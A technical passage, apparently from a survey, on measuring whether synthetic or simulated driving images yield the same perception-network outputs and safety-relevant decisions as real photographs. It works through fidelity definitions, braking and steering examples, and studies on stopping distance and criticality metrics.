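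The confidence threshold can turn a small difference into a disagreement. Suppose the near car in the braking scene gets a confidence of 0.52 in the photograph and 0.48 in the synthetic image. The outputs differ by 0.04 before the threshold, which is within a tolerance of 0.05, but afterwards only the photograph's output includes the car, so the vehicle brakes only in that case. An engineer who wants to predict what the vehicle will do should therefore compare the outputs that the braking software receives.

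In their filter experiment, Cheng and colleagues ran detectors on photographs and on copies redrawn to resemble the simulator CARLA. Even under the best settings, the detectors found some objects in only one image of a pair. There were 112 such objects for FCOS, 117 for SSD300 and 462 for Faster R-CNN. These counts can rank generators for one detector, but they are a poor way to compare detectors, because a detector that reports more boxes can produce more mismatches.

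### Equal averages, equal outputs and equal errors

Saying that a network "performs the same in simulation" can mean several things. Let $y$ be the correct answer for a scene, and let $e(x) = D_{out}(f(x), y)$ be the network's error on an image $x$ of that scene.

- *Equal averages*: over the whole test, the mean error on the synthetic images equals the mean error on the photographs.
- *Equal outputs*: on each pair, the two outputs lie within $\varepsilon_{out}$ of each other. This is output-level fidelity.
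- *Equal errors*: on each pair, the two errors are about the same size, or at least lead to the same verdict.

Equal outputs guarantee errors of similar size. If $D_{out}$ obeys the triangle inequality, as an angle difference does, then

$$|e(x^s) - e(\tilde{x})| \le D_{out}(f(x^s), f(\tilde{x})) \le \varepsilon_{out}.$$

If a network makes similar predictions on the photograph and the synthetic image in every pair, its errors are similar in size on every pair, and so its average errors are similar too. Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose the correct steering angle is 0° in two scenes, and a network steers 4° to the right in the first photograph and 0° in the second. If it steers 0° in the first synthetic image and 4° to the right in the second, the average errors match, but the errors in each scene differ. If it steers 4° to the left in the first synthetic image and 0° in the second,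 the errors match in size in both scenes, but the car leaves the lane on the opposite side.

The inequality also assumes that both images have the same correct answer. If the generator draws the near car half a metre too far to the left, a network that returns the same box for both images is right about one and wrong about the other. Close errors also lead to different verdicts when they fall on opposite sides of the limit. With a limit of 5°, an error of 4.9° passes and an error of 5.1° fails.

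Averages are the easiest of these measures to report because they don't require matching real and synthetic images, but they can be similar even when the errors differ. Cabon and colleagues measured nearly equal tracking scores on KITTI and its synthetic clone, although the kinds of error were different.

### Two generators on the same 1,000 scenes

Equal averages can be misleading. Suppose a network fails on 50 of 1,000 photographs. Two generators each produce a matched synthetic image for every photograph, and an engineer records the network's result on each image.

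| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on both images | 5 | 45 |
| Fails only on the photograph (missed failure) | 45 | 5 |
| Fails only on the synthetic image (false alarm) | 45 | 35 |
| Passes on both images | 905 | 915 |
| Accuracy on the photographs | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the synthetic images | 95% | 92% |
| Synthetic failures that also occur in reality | 10% | 56% |
| Synthetic passes that fail in reality | 4.7% | 0.5% |

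Generator A reproduces the accuracy exactly but is nearly useless for predicting which scenes fail in reality. A given scene has a 5% chance of failing before any synthetic test and still has a 4.7% chance after passing with generator A, because 45 of the 950 passed scenes fail on the photograph. Of the 50 scenes that fail with generator A, only five also fail on the photograph.

Generator B is clearly the better test, even though it understates the network's accuracy by three percentage points and 35 of its 80 failures are false alarms. It exposes 45 of the 50 real failures, and only 5 of the 920 scenes that pass are real failures.

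The reason is that a gap in accuracy depends only on the difference between the two kinds of mistake:

$$\text{accuracy on photographs} - \text{accuracy on synthetic images} = \frac{\text{false alarms} - \text{missed failures}}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

For generator A this is $(45 - 45)/1000 = 0$, and for generator B it is $(35 - 5)/1000 = 3\%$. An equal number of false alarms cancels out any number of missed failures.

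Counting the pairs with the same verdict is better, but when failures are rare, most of the agreement is due to chance. The verdicts match on 91% of generator A's pairs and 96% of generator B's. If the verdicts were independent, they would still match on 90.5% and 87.8%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is 0.05 for generator A and 0.67 for generator B, where 1 is perfect agreement.

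### Do image scores predict output agreement?

Safaei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good image score implies matching outputs, which would let an engineer choose a generator without running the network on its images. On the 425 held-back pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, the rank correlation between input-level fidelity, measured with LPIPS, and output agreement was −0.02 for steering, 0.21 for the drivable area and −0.10 for lane lines. These correlations are weak, so LPIPS was of little use for predicting which pairs would have matching outputs.

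However, all these synthetic images came from one renderer. Their quality probably varied little, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. LPIPS might still separate a good renderer from a bad one.

In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) trained two models to produce realistic-looking driving images: CycleGAN, which works from simulated images, and pix2pix, which they trained on real images and their label masks. To vary the image quality, they saved each model at about 10%, 50% and 90% of its training, which gave them six generators ranging from crude to good.

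They then ran two networks on the results. The detector YOLOv3 looked for vehicles in 1,064 pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI. The steering network DAVE-2 predicted steering angles for images from a model car's indoor track, where they had aligned 197 simulated and recorded real images by hand. For each pair, they measured how much the network's error differed between the generated image and the real one, and correlated that difference with 13 established image scores.

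The table gives some of the correlations, with a range over the three versions of each program. The signs are set so that a positive value means a better image score went with a better match of the errors.

| Score | Detection, CycleGAN | Detection, pix2pix | Steering, CycleGAN | Steering, pix2pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | −0.08 to 0.09 | −0.35 to −0.30 | 0.33 to 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| SSIM | −0.06 to 0.03 | −0.26 to −0.18 | 0.28 to 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
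| Perceptual loss (features of a generic classifier) | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.16 to 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| One-class segmentation score | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.42 |

PSNR was moderately informative about steering on CycleGAN's images, but for detection on pix2pix's images, higher PSNR went with a worse match in YOLOv3's errors. The content of the scene may explain this. A leafy background, for example, is hard to reproduce and lowers PSNR, but it contains no vehicles for YOLOv3 to miss. Lambertenghi and Stocco did not test this explanation.

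The last row is a score that they designed themselves. They further trained a segmentation network on the classes that matter for each task, then used it to check whether the generated image still had the right content in the right place. They compared only the vehicles for detection and only the road for steering. This was the only score with a stable, positive correlation for both tasks and both programs. When they compared all the classes, the correlation for detection fell to between −0.09 and 0.26. The most important factor seems to be whether a second network can still recognise the object that the tested network has to find.

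Even this score is a poor substitute for running the network. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation, and one of 0.15 for about 2%. An engineer who has photographs can compare the outputs directly. The score is more useful where no photograph exists, because it needs only the correct labels, which a simulator supplies.

Scores for whole collections of images appeared to do better. The correlation between FID and the network's average error was 0.24 for detection and 0.64 for steering. But if each correlation was calculated from six averages, one per generator, a value below about 0.81 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

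Lambertenghi and Stocco also tested whether the generated images closed the gap. For detection, only the most fully trained CycleGAN produced errors that did not differ significantly from those on real images in a paired t-test. For steering, three of the six generators did. This test only checks whether the mean difference is zero, so generator A in the example above would also pass it.

Image scores did better on the neurally rendered scenes in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, which varied much more widely in quality. The results are consistent if image scores can detect badly degraded scenes but can't predict which of several images of similar quality will make the network behave differently.

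The same paper reports that further training the detector on rendered or similarly degraded images considerably shrinks the gap between its results on rendered and real images, with little or no loss of performance on real ones. However, this changes the system under test, so the closer agreement is relevant to a vehicle only if that vehicle uses the retrained detector.

### When each output changes the next image

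In the offline, or open-loop, tests described so far, the images are fixed in advance, and the network's output is scored but has no effect on the next image. In an online, or closed-loop, test, the output moves the vehicle and the camera takes the next image from the vehicle's new position, so small differences between outputs can add up.

Suppose the front wheels of a car are off by a small constant angle $\delta$, in radians, and nothing corrects them. If $L$ is the distance between the axles, then after a distance $s$ the car is off its path by about

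$$y \approx \frac{s^2 \delta}{2L}.$$

At 10 m/s and with $L = 2.7$ m, an error of 0.5° puts the car 1.45 m to the side after three seconds, enough to take it out of many lanes. An error this small on a single image would pass most offline tests.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. If the steering angle is off by 2.5° in every image, at 20 images per second, the car is about 7 m off after three seconds when the error is always to the left, but about 12 cm off when it alternates between left and right. The mean absolute error is 2.5° in both cases, so an offline test that reports only this number cannot distinguish them.

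Real lane-keeping networks correct for drift, since the camera records the lane from a new position when the car drifts, and the network should respond by steering back. If it steers back by $k$ radians per metre of drift and the car settles, a constant steering error $b$ leaves the car at a distance $b/k$ from the centre. With $k = 0.02$, an error of 0.5° leaves the car 0.44 m from the centre. If the network reacts only half as strongly to drift in the simulated images, the same error leaves the car 0.87 m from the centre.

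The value of $k$ thus matters as much as the error itself, but a recording of a well-driven car has hardly any of the off-centre images needed to measure $k$. The network may also be less accurate on such images, especially if its training drives stayed near the centre. Its errors can then grow as the car drifts, and the correction can fail when the car is far from the centre.

The timing of disagreements has a similar effect in the braking scene. At 20 m/s and 20 images per second, the car travels one metre per image. Suppose a detector agrees with its real-world behaviour on 190 of 200 simulated images, or 95%. Tracking software that bridges short gaps may hide the other ten if they are scattered over the drive, but if they come in a row just as the near car appears, the brakes engage half a second, or ten metres, too late.

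### Offline and online results compared

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) studied both the step from real to simulated images and the step from single images to a simulated drive. It used three steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, from a public competition run by the online school Udacity.

To compare simulated images with real ones, Ul Haq and colleagues generated 100 random scenarios in the commercial simulator PreScan and, for 92 of them, found a stretch of a real recorded drive with similar steering angles. They called a pair consistent if the network's average error on the two stretches differed by at most 2.5°. 95.6% of the pairs were consistent for Autumn and 96.7% for Komanda, but only 66.3% for Chauffeur. Chauffeur's error was larger on the simulated images in every inconsistent pair. The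 researchers suggest that Chauffeur may have adapted too closely to the texture of real images.

They conclude that simulated images are a reliable alternative to real ones for testing, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests because the tolerance is generous. The three networks' average errors on the real test drive were 0.9°, 1.4° and 1.0°, and Autumn's error could be almost four times as large in simulation and still count as consistent. The paired stretches also show different streets and share only their steering pattern and general conditions, such as sunny weather. The result therefore supports the claim that average errors are roughly equal, but it doesn't show whether the networks fail on the same scenes.

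For the second step, the researchers ran the same simulated scenarios offline and online. Online, the network steered the simulated car, and a departure of 1.5 m or more from the centre of the lane counted as a safety violation. All the large errors in the offline tests led to severe violations online. But many online violations came from small errors that built up over time, without any large offline error, so passing the offline tests was weak evidence of safety.

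Both tests used simulated images, so poor image quality cannot explain the difference. The difference would remain even with a perfect generator if engineers tested the network only on fixed images.

Ul Haq and colleagues then searched for combinations of scenario attributes, such as weather and road type, for which the two tests would agree reliably enough to use only the cheaper offline test. No combination had a probability of agreement above 71%, so they could not recommend skipping the online test for any of them.

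### Virtual and physical laps

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, tested whether simulated drives predict physical ones by running both. They used a Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale model car, on an 11-metre indoor track. They built a virtual copy of the room and track from a high-resolution picture and matched the virtual camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the real one. Three lane-keeping networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, each drove 50 laps on both the physical and virtual tracks.

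The simulated and physical cars had statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles, so comparing only those would have suggested that the simulation was accurate. But the cars followed different paths, and the physical car drove less smoothly, with sharper and more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues attribute this to noisier images and to the delay between a prediction and the car's mechanical response, which their simulator left out.

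They then disturbed the camera images while the cars were driving. They applied 19 kinds of disturbance, such as blur, fog or altered brightness, at five strengths to three networks, which gave 285 conditions to test both in simulation and on the physical track. They scored each lap by how badly and how early the car left the track. The scores matched in 58% of the conditions, were worse on the physical track in 27% and were worse in simulation in 15%.

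Requiring identical scores is strict, because a car that leaves the track one sector later gets a different score. The published counts show better agreement on the simpler question of whether the car stayed on the track. Of the 86 conditions that a car passed in simulation, it passed 61 on the physical track and failed 25. Of the roughly 199 that it failed in simulation, it failed about 181 on the physical track. The verdicts agree in about 85% of the conditions, but would agree in 59% if they were independent. A simulated pass is informative but far from a guarantee, since the car failed on the physical track in 29% of the conditions it passed in simulation, compared with 72% of all conditions.

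The overall pass rates were close, at about 30% in simulation and 28% on the physical track, but the results differed in opposite directions depending on the kind of disturbance. When Stocco and colleagues altered the brightness, contrast or saturation, the cars passed 18 of 45 laps in simulation but 7 of 45 on the physical track. When they reduced the resolution, for instance by JPEG compression, the cars passed 30 laps in simulation and 35 on the physical track. The simulator missed failures in the first case and raised some false alarms in the second, and these errors partly cancelled out in the total.

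Adversarial disturbances, which the team computed to mislead each network, were more effective in simulation. The networks' results were worse there than on the physical track in 16 of 36 conditions and better in none. Under these attacks, Chauffeur failed 8 of its 12 simulated laps and none of its physical laps.

The network's uncertainty helped identify unreliable passes. Stocco and colleagues estimated it by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much the steering angle varied. Among the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty, 21 of 42 failed on the physical track, compared with 4 of 44 among the rest.

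These results do not isolate the effect of the images. The team trained each network separately for the virtual and physical cars, so the two copies had the same design but different weights, and part of the disagreement may come from training. The physical car also differed in friction, battery voltage and delay. Each condition was a single lap per world, so some of the differences may be ordinary variation between laps. Repeating the physical car's laps under the same disturbance would show how often its results agree from lap to lap, which is the most agreement we could expect from a simulator.

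Later research has left the link between images and driving mostly unexamined. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of 235 studies report more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor or perception agreement, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Readers of the other 174 can't check whether a closer match in images went with a closer match in driving. The review also cites evidence that different simulators give different results for the same driver-assistance system, and that repeated runs in one simulator can end differently. If a simulated drive and a physical drive disagree, an engineer should therefore repeat the simulated run before attributing the difference to the generator.

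## Safety-level fidelity: agreement on the errors that matter

Output-level fidelity counts every difference between two outputs, including differences that could not hurt anyone. Suppose a network detects a pedestrian 200 metres away in the photograph but not in the synthetic image. The outputs differ, but a car driving slowly through a town would do the same thing in both cases. Safety-level fidelity excludes such differences by requiring the outputs to agree only where a mistake would be dangerous. An engineer first has to decide where that is, and most of the difficulty is in this decision.

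### The definition on the braking scene

The definition by Cheng and colleagues starts from the scenario description $sd$, in which the near car, the far car and the rain all have the value 1. It takes five steps:

1. Select the attributes that the network can perceive, $\text{pia}(sd)$, for "prediction influencing attributes". A car detector reports cars but not weather, so these are the near car and the far car.
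2. From these, select the attributes whose misperception could be dangerous, $\text{sia}(sd)$, for "safety influencing attributes". Here this is only the near car.
3. Rewrite the network's output on an image $x$ as a scenario description, $\text{inter}(x, f, sd)$. This function replaces the values of the perceivable attributes with what the network reported and copies the others from $sd$. If the network finds no car at all, the result is $\{(\text{near car}, 0), (\text{far car}, 0), (\text{rain}, 1)\}$.
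4. Call two outputs safety-similar, $f(x) \equiv_s f(x')$, if they agree on the dangerous attributes:

$$\text{sia}(\text{inter}(x, f, sd)) = \text{sia}(\text{inter}(x', f, sd)).$$

5. A synthetic image $x^s$ has safety-level fidelity if its output is safety-similar to the output on some real image of the scenario:

$$\exists\, \tilde{x} \in RW(sd): \quad f(x^s) \equiv_s f(\tilde{x}).$$

Steps 4 and 5 are Definitions 4 and 5 in the paper. The table applies them to a matched pair.

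| Network's result on the photograph | Network's result on the synthetic image | Near car, real and synthetic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds both cars | Finds only the near car | 1 and 1 | Faithful |
| Finds neither car | Finds only the near car | 0 and 1 | Not faithful (missed failure) |
| Finds both cars | Finds only the far car | 1 and 0 | Not faithful (false alarm) |
| Finds neither car | Finds only the far car | 0 and 0 | Faithful |

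In the last row, the network overlooks the near car in both the real and the synthetic image. The vehicle would crash, but the synthetic image still counts as faithful because testing on it correctly predicts the crash. Cheng and colleagues intend this, since fidelity is a property of the image, and a faithful image can reveal a serious fault in the network.

Because the definition has no tolerance, it is easy to apply, but it is also easy to satisfy unless the engineer uses matched pairs. A single yes-or-no attribute has only two possible results, and an imperfect network will probably give both somewhere among the photographs in $RW(sd)$. If it does, every synthetic image passes, regardless of what the image shows.

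### Relation to output-level fidelity

Cheng and colleagues describe safety-level fidelity as a relaxation of output-level fidelity, which suggests that any image with output-level fidelity also has safety-level fidelity. This holds if the two outputs are identical, because $\text{inter}$ then returns the same description for both.

Output-level fidelity that allows a tolerance does not guarantee safety-level fidelity, because two close confidences can fall on opposite sides of the detection threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the near car scores 0.49 in the photograph and 0.51 in the synthetic image, the outputs are close, but the vehicle brakes only in the simulation. Safety-level fidelity does not guarantee output-level fidelity either, because the outputs for the far car can differ without breaking safety-level fidelity.

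The implication does hold if the network is far enough from the threshold. Let $c(x)$ be the near car's confidence, $\tau$ the threshold and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. Then

$$|c(x^s) - c(\tilde{x})| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ |c(\tilde{x}) - \tau| > \varepsilon$$

together put both confidences on the same side of $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a confidence of 0.60 in the photograph is safe from disagreement, but anything between 0.45 and 0.55 is not. Those are the scenes where the network is on the edge of failing, and a tester would especially want to get them right.

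The word "relaxation" fits better if the engineer compares the final lists of detected objects and counts the mismatches. Mismatches on dangerous objects are a subset of all mismatches, so counting only those can't give a higher total. The size of the reduction varies a lot. In Cheng and colleagues' filter search, counting only large objects reduced the lowest total on one synthetic dataset from 462 to 215 for the detector Faster R-CNN. For FCOS, the total only fell from 112 to 105, so the two levels were practically the same test.

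### Three synthetic versions of 90 photographs

Cheng and colleagues tried the definition on their 90 KITTI photographs, with three redrawn versions of each. For one version, a style-transfer program repainted the photograph to look like an image from the simulator CARLA. For the other two, they used ControlNet, which makes an image generator follow a guide image. One guide was the outlines in the photograph, and the other was a depth map, which records how far away each point is.

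They then ran SSD300, Faster R-CNN and FCOS on all the images. To keep only the objects that mattered for safety, they discarded those whose boxes had an area below a threshold, assuming that a small object is too far away to be dangerous. Among the remaining objects, they counted those that the detector found in only one image of a pair.

The CARLA-styled images generally had the fewest mismatches and the depth-guided images the most. Cheng and colleagues ran no significance test, and the CARLA style's lead was clearer for some detectors than for others. With the best filter settings for each combination, FCOS had 105 mismatches on the CARLA-styled images and 216 on the outline-guided ones, while SSD300 had 105 and 107. Even 105 mismatches is an average of more than one mismatched large object per pair of images.

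All three sets were made from the photographs, so the experiment gives little evidence about a generator that starts from a description. A developer would normally restyle a simulator's images to look real. Cheng and colleagues instead restyled photographs to look simulated, so that both images of a pair would have the same content. The style-transfer program received the whole photograph, whereas a depth map contains no colours, textures or road markings. The ranking might simply reflect how much of the photograph each method retained, though the experiment did not test this.

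The total also adds missed failures to false alarms. A generator with 100 missed failures and 5 false alarms scores the same as one with 5 missed failures and 100 false alarms, although the first would hide far more danger. Anyone choosing a generator for safety tests should therefore look at the two counts separately.

### The trial with DALL-E 3

The trial with DALL-E 3 is closer to ordinary scenario-based testing, because the generator received only a list of attributes that ChatGPT had drawn up from each photograph. For the restyled images, Cheng and colleagues had divided the picture into a grid and treated "there is a large object in this cell" as a separate safety attribute for each cell. This comparison worked for the restyled images but not for the DALL-E 3 images, because the researchers could not control where DALL-E 3 put the cars. The safety attributes of a photograph and its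 generated counterpart can therefore differ even if the detector makes no mistake on either image.

A single attribute, "there is a near object", would solve this problem, but it is too coarse. If the photograph shows three near cars and the detector misses the one in its own lane, it still reports a near object. Cheng and colleagues rejected this option because it lost too much information. They instead compared how often the detector missed near objects in the real and synthetic images. A generator can pass this equal-averages comparison even if the detector fails on entirely different scenes in the two sets.

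A game engine does not have this difficulty, because the tester sets every car's position. With a text-to-image generator, poor control over positions can prevent the tester from measuring safety-level fidelity, however good the images look.

### Box size and stopping distance

Cheng and colleagues call their area threshold an oversimplified substitute for a safety analysis. The size of the error is easy to work out. A vehicle travelling at speed $v$, with a reaction time $t$ and a deceleration $a$, stops within

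$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 7 m/s², the stopping distance is about 28 m at 50 km/h and 129 m at 130 km/h. Suppose the detector misses a stationary car 60 m ahead. At 50 km/h, the vehicle can travel another 32 m before it must detect the car. At 130 km/h, it is already too late to stop. Braking can no longer prevent a collision above about 82 km/h, but the car's box in the image is the same size at every speed.

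An area threshold also discards small nearby objects along with distant ones. Seen from behind, a car is about 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, a pedestrian 0.5 m by 1.7 m, and a lorry 2.5 m by 3.5 m. The area of a box shrinks with the square of the distance, so a threshold that discards cars beyond 60 m also discards pedestrians beyond about 34 m but keeps lorries up to 108 m. A pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van is discarded at an even shorter distance.

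### Distance, time and braking effort

A better measure compares the real distance with the distance the vehicle needs to stop. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) does this for a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 mph (40 km/h), the car's stopping distance was 19 m, so the detector had to report the sign with a confidence of at least 0.75 before the car came that close. It did not, and the paper classes the result as unsafe.

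For moving objects, the other vehicle's speed also matters. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) counts an object as critical if it is closer than the safe following distance in RSS, a set of formal rules for safe driving. If the missed car 60 m ahead is also driving at 130 km/h and can brake only as hard as the vehicle behind it, the safe distance is little more than the 36 m driven during the reaction time, so the error is not critical.

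Other criteria use time. Time-to-collision is the distance divided by the closing speed, the speed at which the gap shrinks. Lyssenko's work on pedestrian detection moved from distance to time. Lyssenko et al. (2021), in *From Evaluation to Verification*, weighted errors by distance alone, after finding in CARLA that the overlap between predicted and correct outlines fell steadily as pedestrians got farther away. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems*, used the worst-case time-to-collision. They computed every position that the vehicle and the pedestrian could reach to find how soon the two could meet.

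On recorded drives, this criterion identified potentially dangerous encounters in which the detector had failed, including some where software that tracks objects over time had not compensated. Two networks with similar overall performance differed significantly in the number of critical encounters, a difference that the usual accuracy scores would not have revealed. As *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) explains, earlier measures based on time-to-collision assumed that everyone keeps the same speed and direction, which is a poor assumption for a pedestrian at the kerb.

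Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, ask how hard the vehicle would have to brake to make up for an error. For a missed object that moves at constant speed, at a distance $R$ and with closing speed $\Delta v$, the required deceleration is

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2(R - \Delta v\, t)}.$$

Here is the car 60 m ahead again, with the reaction time of 1 s used above. (Kaul and colleagues allow an automated vehicle 0.3 s.)

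| Vehicle's speed | Speed of the missed car | Time-to-collision | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0 | 4.3 s | 2.1 m/s² |
| 130 km/h | 0 | 1.7 s | 27 m/s² (impossible) |
| 130 km/h | 110 km/h | 10.8 s | 0.3 m/s² |

In these three cases, time-to-collision and braking effort rank the errors the same way. They can disagree because the required braking also depends on the closing speed. With $T$ as the time-to-collision, the formula becomes $a = \Delta v / (2(T - t))$. At a time-to-collision of 4 s, a closing speed of 5 m/s requires braking at 0.8 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice, while 30 m/s requires 5 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. A limit on time-to-collision would treat the two errors alike. In recorded drives, Kaul and colleagues found 3,237 missed objects that would have required braking at more than 3 m/s², and 32% of them had a time-to-collision above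 4 s.

Across three detection systems and two datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. This supports the basic idea of safety-level fidelity, since most perception errors seem to be harmless. But the count depends heavily on how a possible collision is defined. With a cautious check of whether the two vehicles could meet if they accelerated, braked or swerved within normal limits, 2,946 missed objects in the nuScenes dataset were critical or worse. With a narrow check that follows one predicted path for each vehicle, only 47 were.

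Neither number is right, because the cautious check rates too many missed cars as critical and the narrow check can overlook a collision caused by a lane change. About 90% of the missed cars that the cautious check rated as critical were not in the vehicle's path, and many were over 20 m to the side, for example on the opposite carriageway. An engineer who used this check to select the safety attributes would include nearly every car in the scene, making safety-level fidelity almost as strict as output-level fidelity. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding errors worth inspecting and say that the scores do not replace closed-loop tests.

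Other work adds factors missing from these formulas. *EPSM* (2025) accounts for how severe the collision would be, using a model based on pedestrian accidents. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) finds that the same failure rate does more damage on the open road when vehicles drive fast, and more damage at intersections when they drive slowly.

### The effect on the vehicle's decision

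All these criteria are guesses about what the vehicle would do. If the planner (the software that decides how to steer and brake) is available, an engineer can run it to find out. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a planner on recorded traffic. They gave it the correct objects in a scene, then the objects a detector had reported, and measured how much the planned positions differed. A missed car in a distant car park has almost no effect on the plan, so it adds little to the measured error. In scenes where this measure and standard scores disagreed about which detector output was worse, people sided with the planner-based measure 79% of the time.

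*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives a geometric reason why many errors have no effect. If the planner chooses the action with the highest expected utility, errors in some directions, however large, do not change its preference between two actions. Errors in other directions can make the better action look worse or better than it should. The same geometry applied to the linear scorer, which changed its answer only if the pixel errors lined up with its weights.

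A planner can also show where an object would matter before anyone knows whether there is one. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) insert a hypothetical object at one place after another and record where it changes the planned action. To save computation, they then run a detector at high resolution only in those places and on the detections that the current action depends on. On three driving datasets, the vehicle's action was the same as with full high-resolution detection in about 98% of frames, at about a quarter of the pixels. The action chosen with full high-resolution detection may not be the correct one, but the result suggests that a braking decision usually depends on a small part of the image.

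Their method would also be a principled way to choose the safety attributes, and it shows two weaknesses of a fixed list. An object's relevance depends on how the vehicle is moving and on which other objects the network has detected. For a braking system, an unseen object matters only if it is in a corridor in front of the vehicle. The corridor grows with speed and shrinks when the vehicle is already slowing down. If the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can, the corridor is empty, because no further object could make it brake harder. So the far car in the braking scene may be irrelevant only as long as the network has detected the near one. If the network misses the near car, the far car could be the only reason the vehicle slows down.

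The other weakness arises when detecting either of two objects is enough to trigger the right action. Suppose two nearby cars are side by side, and the vehicle makes an emergency stop if it detects either one. A test that removes one car at a time would class both as irrelevant, because the vehicle still brakes for the other, but missing both causes a crash. If the engineer instead lists both cars as safety attributes, a detector that misses the left car in the photograph and the right car in the synthetic image fails the equality test, even though the vehicle brakes in both cases.

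*SURE-Val* (2023) notes that planners make errors too, which puts the validity of results that depend on them in doubt. A planner that does not respond to cyclists, for example, would make every missed cyclist look harmless. The paper also describes the validation of relevance criteria in general as lacking, and notes that some researchers show only a few plausible scenes.

### Collisions in simulated drives

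One can check a criterion by testing whether it predicts collisions. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 lidar-based detectors in the same driving system in CARLA, driving 36 routes with each, and correlated the number of collisions with scores computed from the detections. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report a similar comparison for a score that penalises boxes that leave part of an object uncovered or place it too far away.

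| Score | Correlation with collisions, Schreier and colleagues | Correlation with collision rate, Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision (all objects count equally) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Average precision, nearer objects count more | 0.96 | not tested |
| nuScenes score (adds errors in position, size, direction and speed) | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| nuScenes score combined with the safety-oriented score | not tested | 0.93 |
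| Average change in the planned path | 0.77 | not tested |

Giving more weight to dangerous errors improved the prediction in both studies. Surprisingly, the planner-based score in the last row predicted collisions less well than plain average precision, even though it should be closest to what the vehicle does. This may be because the score is averaged over the whole drive, so it also counts harmless changes to the plan, such as slowing down a little earlier.

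With only 16 detectors, the difference is uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from 0.44 to 0.92, and the detectors were eight designs, each at two stages of training. Schreier and colleagues also used a single planner, and they measured the shift in the planned path rather than Philion and colleagues' score. These correlations can support the choice of a criterion for ranking whole detectors, but they do not show that the criterion is accurate for an individual missed car.

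A more direct method is to insert the error into a simulated drive. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this with six types of perception error and measures their effect on collisions and on the smallest distance to another vehicle. For the braking scene, an engineer could run the drive once with the correct detections and once with the near car removed from them. If only the second run ends in a crash, the near car belongs on the list.

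The engineer would also have to decide how long the car stays deleted. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario with a stopped car in which the tracking software loses the car only after the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses cause a crash. A mismatch on one image would not be dangerous there, but a generator that causes it once may well cause it fourteen times in a row. Safety-level fidelity of a single image therefore cannot show whether the simulated drive would end as the real one does.

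### Attributes missing from the description

Safety-level fidelity compares only what the scenario description lists, so it can miss a dangerous mismatch in anything the description leaves out. In the braking scene, for example, the description records whether a near car is present but not how far away it is. Suppose the car is 20 m ahead. The detector finds it in both images, but puts it at 35 m in the photograph and at the correct 20 m in the synthetic image. At 50 km/h the vehicle needs 28 m to stop, so it brakes at once in the simulation but not on the road. Both outputs are still "near car: 1", so the synthetic image passes the fidelity check.

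Liao and colleagues show that standard scores rate two boxes equally when one puts a lorry slightly too near and the other puts it too far away by the same amount, even though only the second could cause a collision.

The natural fix is to add the distance to the description, but the definition requires equality, and two measured distances are almost never equal. An image would fail if the detector reported 20.1 m in one case and 20.2 m in the other. The engineer could use ranges instead, such as "under 28 m" and "over 28 m", but then 27.9 m and 28.1 m would count as opposite results, just like confidences of 0.49 and 0.51. Allowing a tolerance would turn the measure into output-level fidelity for selected objects, which may be the most practical form of the idea.

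Detections of objects that are not in the scene can cause the same problem. If streaks of synthetic rain make the detector report a pedestrian in front of the vehicle, and the description has no entry for pedestrians, $\text{inter}$ cannot represent the error. The image still has safety-level fidelity, even though the vehicle makes an emergency stop in the simulation. The grid that Cheng and colleagues used for the restyled images handles such errors better because empty cells also have values.

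Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined "safety concerns" precisely, and that they assume the vehicle will make the same decision whenever the safety attributes agree. Interviews with practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, suggest that this assumption often fails. Participants said that simplified scenes can omit objects or effects that matter on the road, and that a simulation good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception.

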